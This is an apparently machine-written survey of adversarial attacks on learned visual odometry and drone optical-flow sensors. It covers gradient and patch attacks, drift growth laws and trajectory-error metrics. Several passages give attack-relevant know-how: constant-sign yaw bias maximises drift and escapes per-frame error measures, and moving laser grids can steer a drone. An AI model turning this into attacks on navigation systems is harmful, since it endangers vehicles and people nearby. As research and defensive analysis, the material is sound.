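# Adversarial attacks on learned visual odometry and ego-motion estimation

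## How a camera's motion is estimated and what it means to attack the estimate

Visual odometry estimates a camera's path from its images. Software compares each image with the one before it, works out how the camera moved in between, and joins these motions into a path. Drones, cars, robots and augmented-reality headsets use it, often where satellite positioning is weak or missing. An adversarial attack on visual odometry is a deliberate change to the images, or to the scene in front of the camera, that makes the estimated path wrong. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2016, when the targets were the simple optical-flow sensors that hold a drone steady. By 2026 the targets included large neural networks that estimate many camera positions at once.

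Take a drone that inspects shelves in a warehouse, where the roof blocks satellite signals. It films at 30 images a second and flies at one metre a second, so it moves about 3.3 cm between one image and the next. In that time the nearby shelves shift noticeably across the picture and the far wall hardly at all. From these shifts the software estimates the relative pose, meaning the rotation and translation that take the camera from one frame to the next. The camera's own motion also goes by the name ego-motion. If $T_k$ is the camera's position and orientation at frame $k$ and $\Delta T_k$ the estimated relative pose, then

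$$T_{k+1} = T_k \, \Delta T_k .$$

The trajectory is the list of all $T_k$. Each entry depends on every relative pose before it, so an error in one relative pose carries into every later entry.

### Why one camera cannot recover scale

Images from a single camera do not determine the overall size of the scene. Let a point in the scene have coordinates $X$ as measured from the first camera position and $RX + t$ as measured from the second, where the rotation $R$ and the translation $t$ encode the relative pose. A camera records only the direction to a point. Multiplying both $X$ and $t$ by a positive number $s$ changes the second set of coordinates to $s(RX + t)$, which lies in the same direction. A corridor filmed by a camera that advances one metre therefore gives the same images as a perfect model of it at one hundredth of the size, filmed by a camera that advances one centimetre. This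 ambiguity affects the distance travelled but not the rotation or the direction of travel.

Engineers usually get the length of the camera's translation from the known size of an object, the camera's height above the ground or an inertial sensor, according to *TartanVO* (Wang, Hu and Scherer, 2020). Neural networks sometimes seem to manage without any of these. A network trained on KITTI, a standard dataset filmed from a car, can memorise the scale that goes with the camera's fixed height. If the camera were raised slightly, the same motion of the car would produce less image motion on the road, so the network would underestimate the speed. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their network to output only the direction of travel, by scaling both the estimated and the true translation to length one before comparing them.

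Scale can also drift along a route. Bian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Scale-consistent Depth and Ego-motion Learning from Monocular Video*, observed that earlier networks trained on single-camera video gave each short snippet its own scale, so the motions could not be joined into one long path. An attacker can target the length of a step as well as its direction, because a system that looks at two frames from one camera has no measurement of its own to check that length against.

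### Four designs

Geometric pipelines are hand-built. They take in images together with the camera's calibration (its focal length and image centre) and solve for the motion by optimisation. ORB-SLAM3, which Campos, Elvira and colleagues (2020) released as open-source software, is the usual representative. It finds corners in each image and attaches a short binary code, a descriptor, to each. It then predicts where each corner should reappear if the camera keeps its velocity, and looks for a matching descriptor in a small window around that spot. The matches go to bundle adjustment, which shifts the camera poses $T_i$ and the scene points $p_j$ until the points project as closely as possible onto the places where the images show them:

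$$\min_{T,\,p} \sum_{i,j} \rho\left( \lVert z_{ij} - \pi(T_i, p_j) \rVert^2 \right)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the observed position of point $j$ in image $i$, $\pi$ is the projection into the image, and $\rho$ is a function that grows slowly for large errors, which limits how much one bad match can change the solution.

Bad matches, or outliers, are the main danger for this design, and it has several filters against them. *Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?* (Cioffi and Scaramuzza, 2026) describes the one in ORB-SLAM3's tracking. The system runs its optimiser for ten steps, then drops every match whose error fails a statistical test, and it goes through this cycle four times. If fewer than seven matches survive (the threshold in the paper's experiments), ORB-SLAM3 tries to match against an earlier reference image, called a keyframe, and then against its whole map. If that fails too, it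 has lost tracking and outputs no pose, which an operator can at least notice.

Many pipelines also run a fitting method called RANSAC. It randomly draws just enough matches to determine a motion (five, for two views from a calibrated camera), computes that motion, and counts how many of the remaining matches fit it. After many draws, it keeps the motion that fits the most matches. If half the matches are wrong, all five in a draw are correct only about once in 32 draws, and about 145 draws give a 99% chance of at least one with no wrong matches. Only this count determines which motion is kept, so if a pattern on a wall yields more mutually consistent matches than everything else in view, RANSAC keeps the pattern's motion and discards the scene's.

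Direct methods are geometric pipelines that don't use corners or descriptors. In *Direct Sparse Odometry*, Engel, Koltun and Cremers (2016) sample pixels from any region with some change in brightness, even a mostly white wall. They then look for the camera motion and pixel depths that minimise the photometric error, which is the difference in brightness between a pixel and the place where it should land in another image. This helps where corners are scarce, but according to Cioffi and Scaramuzza, it makes direct methods more sensitive to changes in lighting and to surfaces that are not matte.

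Pose networks replace the whole procedure with one neural network, which takes two stacked images and outputs six numbers, three for rotation and three for translation. The networks most relevant here learn by view synthesis, which needs no record of the true motion. During training, a second network estimates the depth of every pixel. The training program uses the depth and the estimated pose to warp one image into the viewpoint of the other, and the difference between the warped image and the real image from that viewpoint serves as the training signal.

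Moving objects spoil that signal, because no camera motion explains them. Bian and colleagues handle this with a mask. They compute the depth of each pixel twice, once by carrying the first image's depth over to the second viewpoint ($D_1$) and once from the second image itself ($D_2$), and weight the pixel by

$$M = 1 - \frac{|D_1 - D_2|}{D_1 + D_2}.$$

A pixel whose two depths are 10 m and 6 m gets a weight of 0.75, and one whose depths agree gets a weight of 1. Training also penalizes this disagreement, which encourages a consistent scale from one pair of frames to the next. Bian, Zhan and colleagues (2021) named the improved method SC-Depth in *Unsupervised Scale-consistent Depth Learning from Video*. However, the mask is used only in training. In use, the pose network has no list of matches and no step that discards suspicious regions, so every pixel can influence its estimate.

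Flow-based odometry estimates motion in two steps. In TartanVO, a matching network estimates optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel, and a pose network then converts the flow into a rotation and a direction of travel. Two extra input channels give the pose network each pixel's position relative to the lens, so that the estimate holds up when the camera changes. Wang and colleagues trained the system on TartanAir, a collection of more than 400,000 simulated frames from varied scenes, and ran it unchanged on real recordings. TartanVO has no explicit step for rejecting outliers, so any resistance to wrong flow comes from the pose network's learned weights. Some successors, such as DytanVO, which segments moving objects, and CUVO, which screens out unreliable regions, add a filter (Kuczkowski and Ruotsalainen, *PoseFM*, 2026).

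Some systems combine learned matching with bundle adjustment, using a network to find matches and geometry to compute the pose from them. DROID-SLAM takes a video with camera calibration. Its network proposes where each pixel moved and assigns each proposal a confidence. Bundle adjustment then solves for poses and depths, weighting the proposals by confidence, and the resulting corrected flow goes back into the network for another round. DPVO does the same with a sparse set of small image squares, which its literature also calls patches, though they are unrelated to adversarial patches. Both systems give a doubtful match a small weight instead of discarding it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DINO-VO* that more than half of the squares DPVO picks at random end up with weights below 0.5. The network that a hostile pattern might mislead also assigns the weights, so the effect of an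 attack depends on whether the confidence drops when the flow is wrong.

Since about 2024, a fifth family has emerged. Multi-view pose models take in dozens of images at once and output all the camera poses and depths together. *AMB3R-SLAM* (Wang and Agapito, 2026) builds a complete system around such a model. It deliberately omits bundle adjustment, which assumes a static world, whereas the model has learned from footage full of moving things. The system rejects errors by discarding whole relative poses. It accepts a long-range link between two stretches of video only if the model's confidence stays high and the two stretches show enough of the same place.

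### Odometry, SLAM and loop closure

Campos and colleagues distinguish visual odometry from visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) by what each can match. Most odometry systems match new images only against the last few seconds of input, so their estimate drifts even when the camera circles in one room. Visual SLAM also builds a map and matches new images against older parts of it. When it recognises a place from much earlier in the route, it performs loop closure, computing the mismatch between where the camera should be and where the estimate puts it, and spreading the correction back along the path. ORB-SLAM3 corrects rotation, position and scale together during loop closure.

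The benefit of loop closure depends on the route and the system, as Pang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *HyVGGT-VO* by running the same software with loop closure off and on. The KITTI figures give the translation error as a percentage of the distance driven, and the others give the typical distance from the true path. EuRoC consists of indoor drone flights, and TUM RGB-D consists of room-scale indoor recordings.

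| System and test | Odometry only | With loop closure |
|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3, KITTI route 00 | 22.89% | 3.09% |
| ORB-SLAM3, KITTI routes 06–10 | 12.60% | 6.65% |
| DROID-SLAM, KITTI routes 06–10 | 18.02% | 18.14% |
| DROID-SLAM, EuRoC | 0.19 m | 0.02 m |
| DROID-SLAM, TUM RGB-D | 9.88 cm | 2.96 cm |

Loop closure greatly improves DROID-SLAM's accuracy indoors but does not improve it on long drives, and it can also increase error. In Cioffi and Scaramuzza's tests on TartanAir, DPV-SLAM, which adds loop closure to DPVO, had an average error of 1.76 m, against 0.24 m for plain DPVO. They attribute the difference mainly to false loops. An attacker who can make two places look alike might therefore cause loop closure to add error instead of correcting it.

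The labels "odometry" and "SLAM" don't always separate systems clearly, because several odometry systems have gained loop closure. *LDSO* (2018), for instance, adds it to Direct Sparse Odometry. To interpret any result about an attack on "SLAM", a reader needs to know whether the loop-closure module was running and whether the route ever returned to an earlier place.

### Which designs lead in 2026

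No single design is the most accurate on every benchmark. On TartanAir, systems that combine learned matching with bundle adjustment do best. Cioffi and Scaramuzza measured average errors of 0.24 m for DPVO and 0.28 m for DROID-SLAM, while ORB-SLAM3 lost tracking on seven of the 15 sequences. On UZH-FPV, a set of fast racing-drone flights, a hybrid that adds DROID-SLAM's matching network and confidences to ORB-SLAM3 did best, with an average error of 0.63 m against 1.38 m for DPVO. On KITTI's drives of up to five kilometres, Wang and Agapito's multi-view system averaged 13.11 m, against 18.65 m for the best rival that also works on live video and 100.28 m for DROID-SLAM. They did not include ORB-SLAM3 in that comparison or test on UZH-FPV.

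ORB-SLAM3 is still competitive. With loop closure off, it had the lowest translation error of all the systems that Pang and colleagues ran on KITTI routes 06 to 10, but its error was 76% on route 01, a motorway with little texture.

Networks that use only two frames are less accurate than multi-frame methods on hard sequences. Kuczkowski and Ruotsalainen report errors on TartanAir of 3.08 m for their flow-based network and 3.34 m for TartanVO, more than ten times DPVO's error. On KITTI the gap is smaller, and multi-frame methods are not always more accurate. Studies that attack a plain pose network or TartanVO are therefore testing designs that are no longer the most accurate, which affects how their results should be interpreted.

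Comparing errors across papers is risky even for unattacked systems. On TUM RGB-D, *FoundationSLAM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an error of 3.8 cm for DROID-SLAM, while Wang and Agapito report 15.8 cm. *AIM-SLAM* (2026) lists both figures in one table, and they most likely differ because one run had the camera's calibration and the other did not. On the first easy TartanAir sequence, ORB-SLAM3's error is 0.17 m in Cioffi and Scaramuzza's table, where settings were tuned for each dataset, and 13.61 m in Chen and colleagues' table.

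### What an attack changes

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ to an input $x$, small by some agreed measure, that an attacker chooses to increase the error of the output. The usual measure caps the change to each pixel value at $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8$ on the common scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of value 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108, which most viewers would not notice. Most work on adversarial examples concerns classifiers, where an attack succeeds when the predicted label changes. When the output is a pose, an attack's success depends on the size and direction of the error it causes. Direction matters because errors that point the same way add up along the path.

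Write $f(x)$ for the estimated motion, $y$ for the true one and $L$ for the distance between them. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes one step. It computes how $L$ responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases $L$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh each time:

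$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big( x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y)\big) \Big)$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and keeps it in the valid range. PGD usually does more harm than FGSM for the same $\varepsilon$, because the gradient at the original image soon becomes inaccurate for the changed image.

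An adversarial patch reverses the bargain. It covers only part of the image, but inside that part the pixels may take any value that a printer or screen can show. An attacker can fit a patch to a single recording. A universal patch $P$ has to work on routes it was never fitted to, so the attacker maximises the average error over many trajectories $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$\max_P \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(A(x_i, P)), y_i\big)$$

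The function $A$ inserts the patch into each frame at the right place, size and slant.

All these methods need the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels. Pose networks and TartanVO provide it directly, and so do DROID-SLAM and DPVO, whose bundle adjustment is differentiable. ORB-SLAM3 does not, because a corner either passes the detector's threshold or fails it, so a tiny change to a pixel usually alters nothing. Attackers of geometric pipelines therefore have to use their knowledge of the matching procedure or search by trial and error.

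Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full design and the weights, and can therefore compute gradients. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has only part of this, such as the architecture without the weights, or one component without the rest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most feed in images and observe the output, and often optimises against a substitute model in the hope that the result transfers. These categories overlap in odometry because systems share public components. Wang and colleagues used a pretrained flow network in TartanVO, Cioffi and Scaramuzza moved DROID-SLAM's flow network into ORB-SLAM3, and Chen and colleagues kept a published depth model frozen inside DINO-VO. Anyone who learns which public component a product contains can compute exact gradients for that component.

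Finally, attacks differ in where the change happens. An attack on the digital image requires the power to alter data between the camera and the estimator. Whoever has it can give each frame a fresh perturbation and can touch every pixel. An attack on the scene requires only a poster, a sticker or a screen in the right place, but one pattern then has to work in all the frames as the camera approaches, turns and passes. If $K$ is the camera's calibration matrix and the patch lies on a flat surface with normal $n$ at distance $d$ from the camera, its image changes between two frames by the mapping

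$$H = K\left(R + \frac{t\,n^{\top}}{d}\right)K^{-1},$$

so the pattern grows, skews and slides in a way that depends on the very motion under attack. Print colours, lighting and blur add their own distortions.

The points on a motionless poster are fixed in the scene, so a system that matches them correctly gets the correct camera motion, whatever the poster shows. A static pattern can do harm only by causing wrong matches, for instance with a repeated motif whose corners all look alike, or by disrupting a network's output directly. But the points in a video playing on a screen move relative to the wall, so even perfect matches on them indicate a motion that the camera never made.

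## How small errors per frame add up to drift

An attack on odometry can succeed by causing only a small error in each frame. A tenth of a degree is enough if the error repeats over a few hundred frames, because the system adds each new motion estimate to the last estimated pose. Drift is the growing gap between the estimated path and the true one. How fast it grows depends on whether the errors are in rotation or translation, and on whether they keep the same sign.

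### The path as a chain of matrices

A 4×4 matrix can hold a rotation and a translation together, so that joining two motions becomes one multiplication:

$$T_k = \begin{pmatrix} R_k & p_k \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta T_k = \begin{pmatrix} \Delta R_k & \Delta t_k \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $R_k$ is the camera's orientation at frame $k$ and $p_k$ its position, while $\Delta R_k$ and $\Delta t_k$ are the rotation and translation of the relative pose. If the camera starts at the origin, its pose after $N$ frames is $T_N = \Delta T_0 \, \Delta T_1 \cdots \Delta T_{N-1}$. Multiplying this out gives the position:

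$$p_N = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} R_k \, \Delta t_k, \qquad R_k = \Delta R_0 \, \Delta R_1 \cdots \Delta R_{k-1}$$

An error in the translation $\Delta t_j$ affects only one term of the sum, so it shifts every later position by the same amount and leaves the shape of the path intact. An error in the rotation $\Delta R_j$ is a factor in every $R_k$ after frame $j$, so it rotates the rest of the route about the point where the error occurred. A rotation error of $\theta$ radians moves a position $r$ metres from that point by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$, or about $r\theta$ when $\theta$ is small. An error of one degree moves a position 100 m away by 1.75 m.

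The distance $r$ is the straight-line distance from where the rotation error occurred, not the distance driven. A robot that returns to that point after a single rotation error has no position error there, although its heading is still wrong. More generally, Zhang and Scaramuzza (2019) derived in *Rethinking Trajectory Evaluation for SLAM* that, to first order, the error of any pose is the sum of all the earlier relative errors, each multiplied by a matrix that accounts for the motion since.

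### Four growth laws

Suppose a camera moves straight ahead for $N$ frames. If each estimated translation is off by the same small amount $a$, the errors add up to $Na$. If the errors are random, independent and of typical size $a$, they partly cancel. Their variances add, so the typical total is $a\sqrt{N}$.

Errors in yaw, the rotation to the left or right, build up faster. With a constant yaw bias $b$, the heading is wrong by $kb$ after $k$ frames, so step $k$ goes sideways by about $d \cdot kb$. The sum over all steps is

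$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} d\,k\,b \approx \frac{d\,b\,N^2}{2}.$$

The position error grows quadratically because the software sums the bias twice, first into the heading and then into the position. A constant accelerometer error has the same effect for the same reason, as *Automotive-Radar-Based 50-cm Urban Positioning* (2020) notes in its drift model for cars.

If the yaw errors are instead independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error at frame $j$ turns the remaining $N-j$ steps and moves the end point sideways by $d(N-j)$ times that error. Adding the variances gives a typical sideways error of

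$$d\,\sigma\sqrt{\sum_{j}(N-j)^2} \approx d\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N^3}{3}}.$$

At 5 m/s and 30 frames per second, $d$ is about 0.167 m. The table applies the four laws to translation errors of 1% of a step and yaw errors of 0.1° (0.00175 radians).

| Error in each frame | Growth | After 60 frames (10 m) | After 270 frames (45 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, constant | $Na$ | 0.10 m | 0.45 m |
| Translation, random | $a\sqrt{N}$ | 0.013 m | 0.027 m |
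| Yaw, constant | $dbN^2/2$ | 0.52 m | 10.6 m |
| Yaw, random | $d\sigma\sqrt{N^3/3}$ | 0.08 m | 0.75 m |

The formula for constant yaw error assumes small angles, but after 270 frames the heading is off by 27°. Exact geometry puts the estimated end point 10.4 m to the side of the true one and 1.6 m short of it, for a total error of 10.5 m, slightly less than the 10.6 m in the table.

An attacker therefore gains most from errors of constant sign. For errors of equal size, the ratio of the two yaw laws is about $0.87\sqrt{N}$, so the constant error causes about 7 times as much drift as the random one after 60 frames and 14 times as much after 270. Even a bias much smaller than the system's ordinary noise eventually causes more drift than the noise does. Setting the two laws equal gives $N = \tfrac{4}{3}(\sigma/b)^2$, so a bias one tenth the size of the noise reaches that point after about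 133 frames, or four and a half seconds. Errors that alternate in sign cause almost no drift. If the yaw estimate is 0.1° too far left in one frame and 0.1° too far right in the next, the path is only about 4 cm off after 45 m.

The attack does not have to last for the whole route either. Suppose a poster biases the yaw for 60 frames and then leaves the picture. The heading remains 6° wrong, and the position error keeps growing in proportion to the distance travelled. By 45 m, the error is about 4.2 m, and all but half a metre of it builds up after the poster is out of view.

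If the bias per frame stays the same, flying more slowly increases the sideways error over a fixed distance. For a distance $D = Nd$, the constant-yaw law becomes $bD^2/(2d)$. A drone that flies half as fast takes twice as many frames to cover the same corridor, so its sideways error doubles.

The growth laws assume a straight path and odometry without other sensors or loop closure. On a curved route, a constant translation error turns with the camera, so it partly cancels out. An inertial sensor can slow the growth of drift, and loop closure can stop it when the route returns to a known place.

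### Drift without an attacker

Ordinary drift follows the laws for random errors fairly well. In *Robust Stereo Ego-motion for Long Distance Navigation*, Olson, Matthies and colleagues studied drift for a prototype Mars rover with a stereo camera, whose two lenses make the scale measurable. They reasoned that random orientation errors grow as the square root of the distance travelled and the resulting position error as the distance to the power 3/2, which is the random-yaw law for a fixed step. In their simulation, with half a metre between image pairs and runs of up to 500 m, the error grew faster than linearly. Adding periodic readings from a simulated orientation sensor with 1° of noise made the growth linear, and the error could stay below 1% of the distance.

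Orientation error also appears to be the main source of drift in real recordings. *Improving the Accuracy of Stereo Visual Odometry Using Visual Illumination Estimation* (2016) added an estimate of the sun's direction to stereo odometry, which reduced final position drift by up to 59% in tests on 7.8 km of city driving from KITTI.

Jiang, Klette and Wang (2015), in *Modeling of Unbounded Long-Range Drift in Visual Odometry*, fitted drift to a power of the distance travelled. By the laws above, the exponent should be 0.5 for random translation errors, 1 for constant translation errors, 1.5 for random yaw errors and 2 for constant yaw errors. For a method that only chains frame-to-frame motions, they found exponents of 1.20 on simulated data and 1.23 on a real vehicle's route. Adding bundle adjustment over five frames changed these to 0.98 and 1.64, still below 2, with much less drift overall.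 They simulated the feature matching in every case, with half a pixel of random noise and no wrong matches, so the exponents describe ordinary noise and not the kind of failure an attacker tries to cause.

Errors in successive frames can offset each other. If a system places a landmark slightly too far left in one image, its estimates of the motion from the previous frame and to the next frame are biased in opposite directions. Olson and colleagues reduced navigation error by 27.7% by following the same landmarks through several frames rather than treating each pair of frames separately. An attacker instead wants one frame's error to make an error of the same sign more likely in the next.

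### Relative pose error

The standard measure of error over short stretches is the relative pose error, RPE. Sturm, Burgard and Cremers, in *Evaluating Egomotion and Structure-from-Motion Approaches Using the TUM RGB-D Benchmark*, define it for an interval of $\Delta$ frames. With $T_i$ as the true pose and $\hat T_i$ as the estimate,

$$E_i = \left(T_i^{-1} T_{i+\Delta}\right)^{-1}\left(\hat T_i^{-1} \hat T_{i+\Delta}\right).$$

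This is the motion left over after undoing the true motion from the estimated one. The usual summary is the root mean square of its translation part over all $i$. This gives the drift per frame when $\Delta = 1$, and the drift per second when $\Delta = 30$ and the video runs at 30 frames a second.

Sturm and colleagues found that the translational part of the relative pose error (RPE) is usually sufficient, because a rotation error causes a translation error once the camera moves. This fails at $\Delta = 1$, because a wrong rotation in one frame changes the direction of the following steps, which lie outside the interval. The constant yaw bias of 0.1° therefore has a translational RPE of exactly zero. At $\Delta = 30$ the same bias gives about 13 cm, and the alternating errors give less than half a centimetre. A study that reports only the per-frame translation error could miss an attack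 that moves the path by 10 m.

Also reporting the rotation part helps, but it does not separate the two cases at $\Delta = 1$ either, because both have a rotational RPE of 0.1° in every frame. Squaring the errors before averaging removes their signs. Zhang and Scaramuzza proved in 2019 that relative and absolute error are equivalent to first order, but their relative error is a probability computed from the whole sequence of frame errors together, so the signs still affect it. The equivalence doesn't carry over to the averages that most papers report.

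### Absolute trajectory error

The absolute trajectory error, ATE, compares whole paths. The two paths may use different coordinate systems, so the evaluator first finds the transformation $S$ that brings the estimated positions as close as possible to the true ones, and then takes the root mean square of the remaining distances:

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lVert \operatorname{trans}\!\left(T_i^{-1} S\, \hat T_i\right) \right\rVert^2}$$

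The alignment makes the result depend on where in the route an error happens. For example, the odometry might be perfect along a straight, evenly sampled 100 m route except for a single yaw error of 5°.

| Place of the 5° error | Gap at the end point | RMS error, paths aligned at the first frame only | ATE, whole paths aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 m | 7.9 m | 4.3 m | 0.14 m |
| After 50 m | 4.4 m | 1.8 m | 0.63 m |
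| After 90 m | 0.87 m | 0.16 m | 0.14 m |

The frame error, and therefore the per-frame RPE, is the same in all three rows. If the paths are aligned only at their first frame, the early error has 27 times the effect of the late one. Sturm and colleagues warn against comparing only the start with the end for this reason. Aligning the whole paths changes the order, because the best fit lays the long straight part of the estimate onto the true route and leaves only the short part off it. An error near either end then has little effect, and an error in the middle has the most. The vehicle cannot do this alignment while it is moving, since it would need the true path. After the early error, it would end up 7.9 m from its estimated position, even though the ATE after alignment would be 14 cm.

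In *A Photometrically Calibrated Benchmark For Monocular Visual Odometry*, Engel, Usenko and Cremers (2016) tested how the timing of an error affects measured drift. They took a real camera path and, at different times, either inserted a 10° rotation or reduced the scale to 0.8 of its value from then on. Both the start-to-end drift and the aligned error at the ends of the route depended heavily on when they introduced the error. For recordings that start and end in the same place, they proposed a steadier measure. They align the estimated path once to the true start and once to the true end, then compute the root mean square distance between the two aligned copies.

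Zhang and Scaramuzza (2018), in *A Tutorial on Quantitative Trajectory Evaluation for Visual(-Inertial) Odometry*, explain that the type of alignment has to suit the sensor. A single camera cannot measure scale, so evaluators normally let $S$ also stretch or shrink the estimated path. An attack that made every step 20% too long would then have an ATE of zero. Scaling also limits how large the ATE can get. Engel and colleagues observed that when the drift exceeds the spread of the true positions, the best alignment shrinks the estimate almost to a point. On a circular route with a radius of 20 m, the ATE therefore cannot exceed 20 m, however bad the estimate is, and two attacks near that limit may differ greatly in strength.

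Researchers have other objections to the ATE. Zhang and Scaramuzza call the alignment problematic because it uses the estimate to choose the coordinates in which that estimate is judged. *What's Wrong with the Absolute Trajectory Error?* (2022) argues that a few outliers can dominate the result. *Overlap Displacement Error*, by Mostegel, Ye and colleagues in robotics at Amazon, gives the example of odometry that is perfect 99% of the time but makes one severe turning mistake. Its ATE depends on where in the sequence the mistake falls. They add that relative error may favour one system over 1 m and another over 2 m, with no way to choose between them. They prefer to measure the harm to the robot's map. An error of 10 m after a kilometre in one direction may never cause trouble, but the same error on a return to the starting point makes every wall appear twice on the map.

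The most useful pair of metrics for measuring attacks is probably rotational relative pose error (RPE) and the distance between the estimated and true end points when the two paths are aligned only at the start. Most papers still report absolute trajectory error (ATE), which readers can interpret only if they also know the route's shape, the type of alignment and the clean baseline.

### Percentage drift

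Drift as a percentage of distance travelled looks like a way to compare routes of different lengths. In its simplest form it is the final gap divided by the length of the route. The KITTI version cuts the route into many stretches of length $L$, computes the translation error $\lVert\Delta T_j\rVert$ over each of the $M$ stretches, and averages:

$$E(L) = \frac{100\%}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\lVert \Delta T_j\rVert}{L}$$

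The percentage stays the same on longer routes only if the error grows linearly. For the constant yaw bias above, it rises from 5% after 10 m to 23% after 45 m. For random translation errors, it falls with distance. Jiang and colleagues also criticise the simple form because random drift sometimes shrinks for a while, so repeated runs of the same software on the same data give quite different values. They cite an earlier system whose three outdoor runs had errors of 1.07% over 186 m, 4.86% over 266 m and 1.63% over 366 m.

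A measurement of normal drift shows how much the choice of length and formula can change the reported figure. Yang, Jhan and Tang ran ORB-SLAM3 on images from a 66.48 km drone flight over Taiwan (*Monocular ORB-SLAM3 Evaluation for Multi-Altitude VTOL UAV Mapping*, 2026). They compared its estimates with camera positions from a photogrammetric survey tied to eight measured ground points. The drone passed over the same area at several heights, so the system had chances to recognise places it had already seen. The last two columns of the table give the percentage error, computed in two ways.

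| Length of stretch | Average gap at its end | KITTI-style drift | Drift from positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.35 m | 11.45% | 0.63% |
| 400 m | 2.19 m | 10.54% | 0.54% |
| 3.2 km | 8.89 m | 8.18% | 0.28% |
| 25.6 km | 10.66 m | 1.36% | 0.04% |

The gap grows with distance while both percentages fall. The KITTI-style figure at 50 m is 18 times the one from positions alone because it measures each displacement relative to the camera's orientation at the start of the stretch, so any error in that orientation counts as displacement error. Rotation drift was 16.84° per 100 m over the 50 m stretches and 0.07° over the longest. The constant yaw bias in the worked example amounts to 60° per 100 m, so it is a strong attack even compared with the drift in this system's noisiest stretches.

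Yang and colleagues also ran the software separately on each height's images, which did not form a complete loop. After alignment, the typical position error was 22.95 m at a height of 100 m and 5.49 m at 250 m. Clean error thus varied fourfold for the same software on the same day, so the baseline for an attack has to come from the same route. Alignment had a smaller effect. For the full flight, the error was 7.41 m when they aligned on all 5,330 matched frames and 8.87 m when they used only the first 1,018.

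### Runs that end early

None of these measures applies to a system that has lost tracking, because it has no path to compare. Leaving such runs out of the average can make an attack look harmless. If the attack causes tracking loss on the hardest routes, only the easier routes remain, and the average error may fall below the clean baseline. A path that breaks off early also has less time to drift. In the worked example, the error is 0.52 m if the system stops after 60 frames and 10.5 m if it continues to frame 270.

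Assigning a large number to each lost run does not solve the problem. Engel and colleagues point out that the average then mostly reflects that arbitrary number, or the threshold at which the software counts a run as lost.

In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) first report how many runs return a usable path and then the error of those runs. On eleven undisturbed KITTI routes, all three systems they tested returned a path every time. The median absolute trajectory error (ATE) was 8.2 m for ORB-SLAM2 (the predecessor of ORB-SLAM3), 64.9 m for DPVO and 82.0 m for DROID-SLAM. ORB-SLAM2's error on route 01, however, was 518 m. When a system's error is already about 65 m, a 10 m shift caused by an attack would be hard to detect. One weakness of their count is that a run covering a tenth of the route still qualifies as usable.

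The divergence rate and the median error of the surviving runs can move in opposite directions. *Not Losing Your Way* (2026) describes a drone that draws on walls and drops pebbles to give its camera something to track in a bare corridor. The estimate diverged in fewer runs when the drone marked the corridor, and the lowest rate was 4%, with both methods at half a metre per second. At one metre per second, however, the median error of the surviving runs was higher with both methods than with either alone. The paper therefore recommends looking at the probability of divergence first and at accuracy alongside it.

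Engel and colleagues show both error and failures in one graph. For each error level on the horizontal axis, the curve gives the number of runs whose error stayed below it. The count excludes runs that lost tracking, so the curve levels off below the total number of runs, and the gap is the number of failures.

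## False image motion and the camera-motion estimate, 2016 to 2022

The first attacks in this line of work targeted the optical flow sensors that many small drones carry. Each sensor has a camera that points straight down and a chip that measures how far the ground has shifted from one image to the next, but it does not record the drone's path. The flight controller uses these measurements to hover in place and to check that the drone is moving as commanded. According to *BatMobility* (2023), such sensors are the most common and cheapest way for small drones to steady themselves without satellite positioning, although they fail in the dark and over smooth concrete. The controller acts on each reading immediately, so a false reading moves the drone.

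### Moving the floor under a drone

Davidson, Wu and colleagues showed in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (2016) that a person can steer a drone by changing what its camera films. They studied the attack in simulation and then tried it on two consumer drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and the APM 2.5 ArduCopter. They projected laser grids onto floors of varying texture and then moved the grids, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021).

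The target was the Lucas-Kanade method, a standard way to compute optical flow. The software first picks out corners in the image. Around each corner it takes a small window of $n$ pixels and supposes that the whole window shifts by the same amount $(u, v)$. At pixel $i$, the change in brightness over time, $I_t$, then depends on the shift and on how steeply the brightness varies across the image, $I_x$ and $I_y$:

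$$I_x u + I_y v = -I_t$$

This gives $n$ equations for two unknowns, which the software solves by least squares:

$$\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} = (A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}b$$

The rows of $A$ hold $I_x$ and $I_y$, and $b$ holds the values of $-I_t$. The solution is reliable only where brightness varies in two directions, as it does at corners. Every crossing in a laser grid is such a corner, so the software accepts the crossings as good features. On a plain floor, they may be almost the only features in view.

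If the attacker sweeps the grid to the right, the calculation shows the drone sliding left, because it assumes the ground is stationary. The controller corrects by flying right, so the drone follows the light.

How fast it follows depends on how the software combines the features. The usual sensor averages their displacements, so an attacker needs many corners, as Brighente, in *Drones Security and Privacy*, a set of university lecture slides, points out. Let $s$ be the share of features that belong to the grid and $v_p$ the speed of the grid over the floor. If the drone moves at speed $w$, the grid's features pass the camera at $v_p - w$ and the real ground at $-w$. The average is

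$$s(v_p - w) - (1-s)w = s v_p - w,$$

and an idealised controller that does nothing except bring this average to zero settles at $w = s v_p$. A grid that supplies 40% of the features and moves at half a metre per second would pull the drone along at 0.2 m/s.

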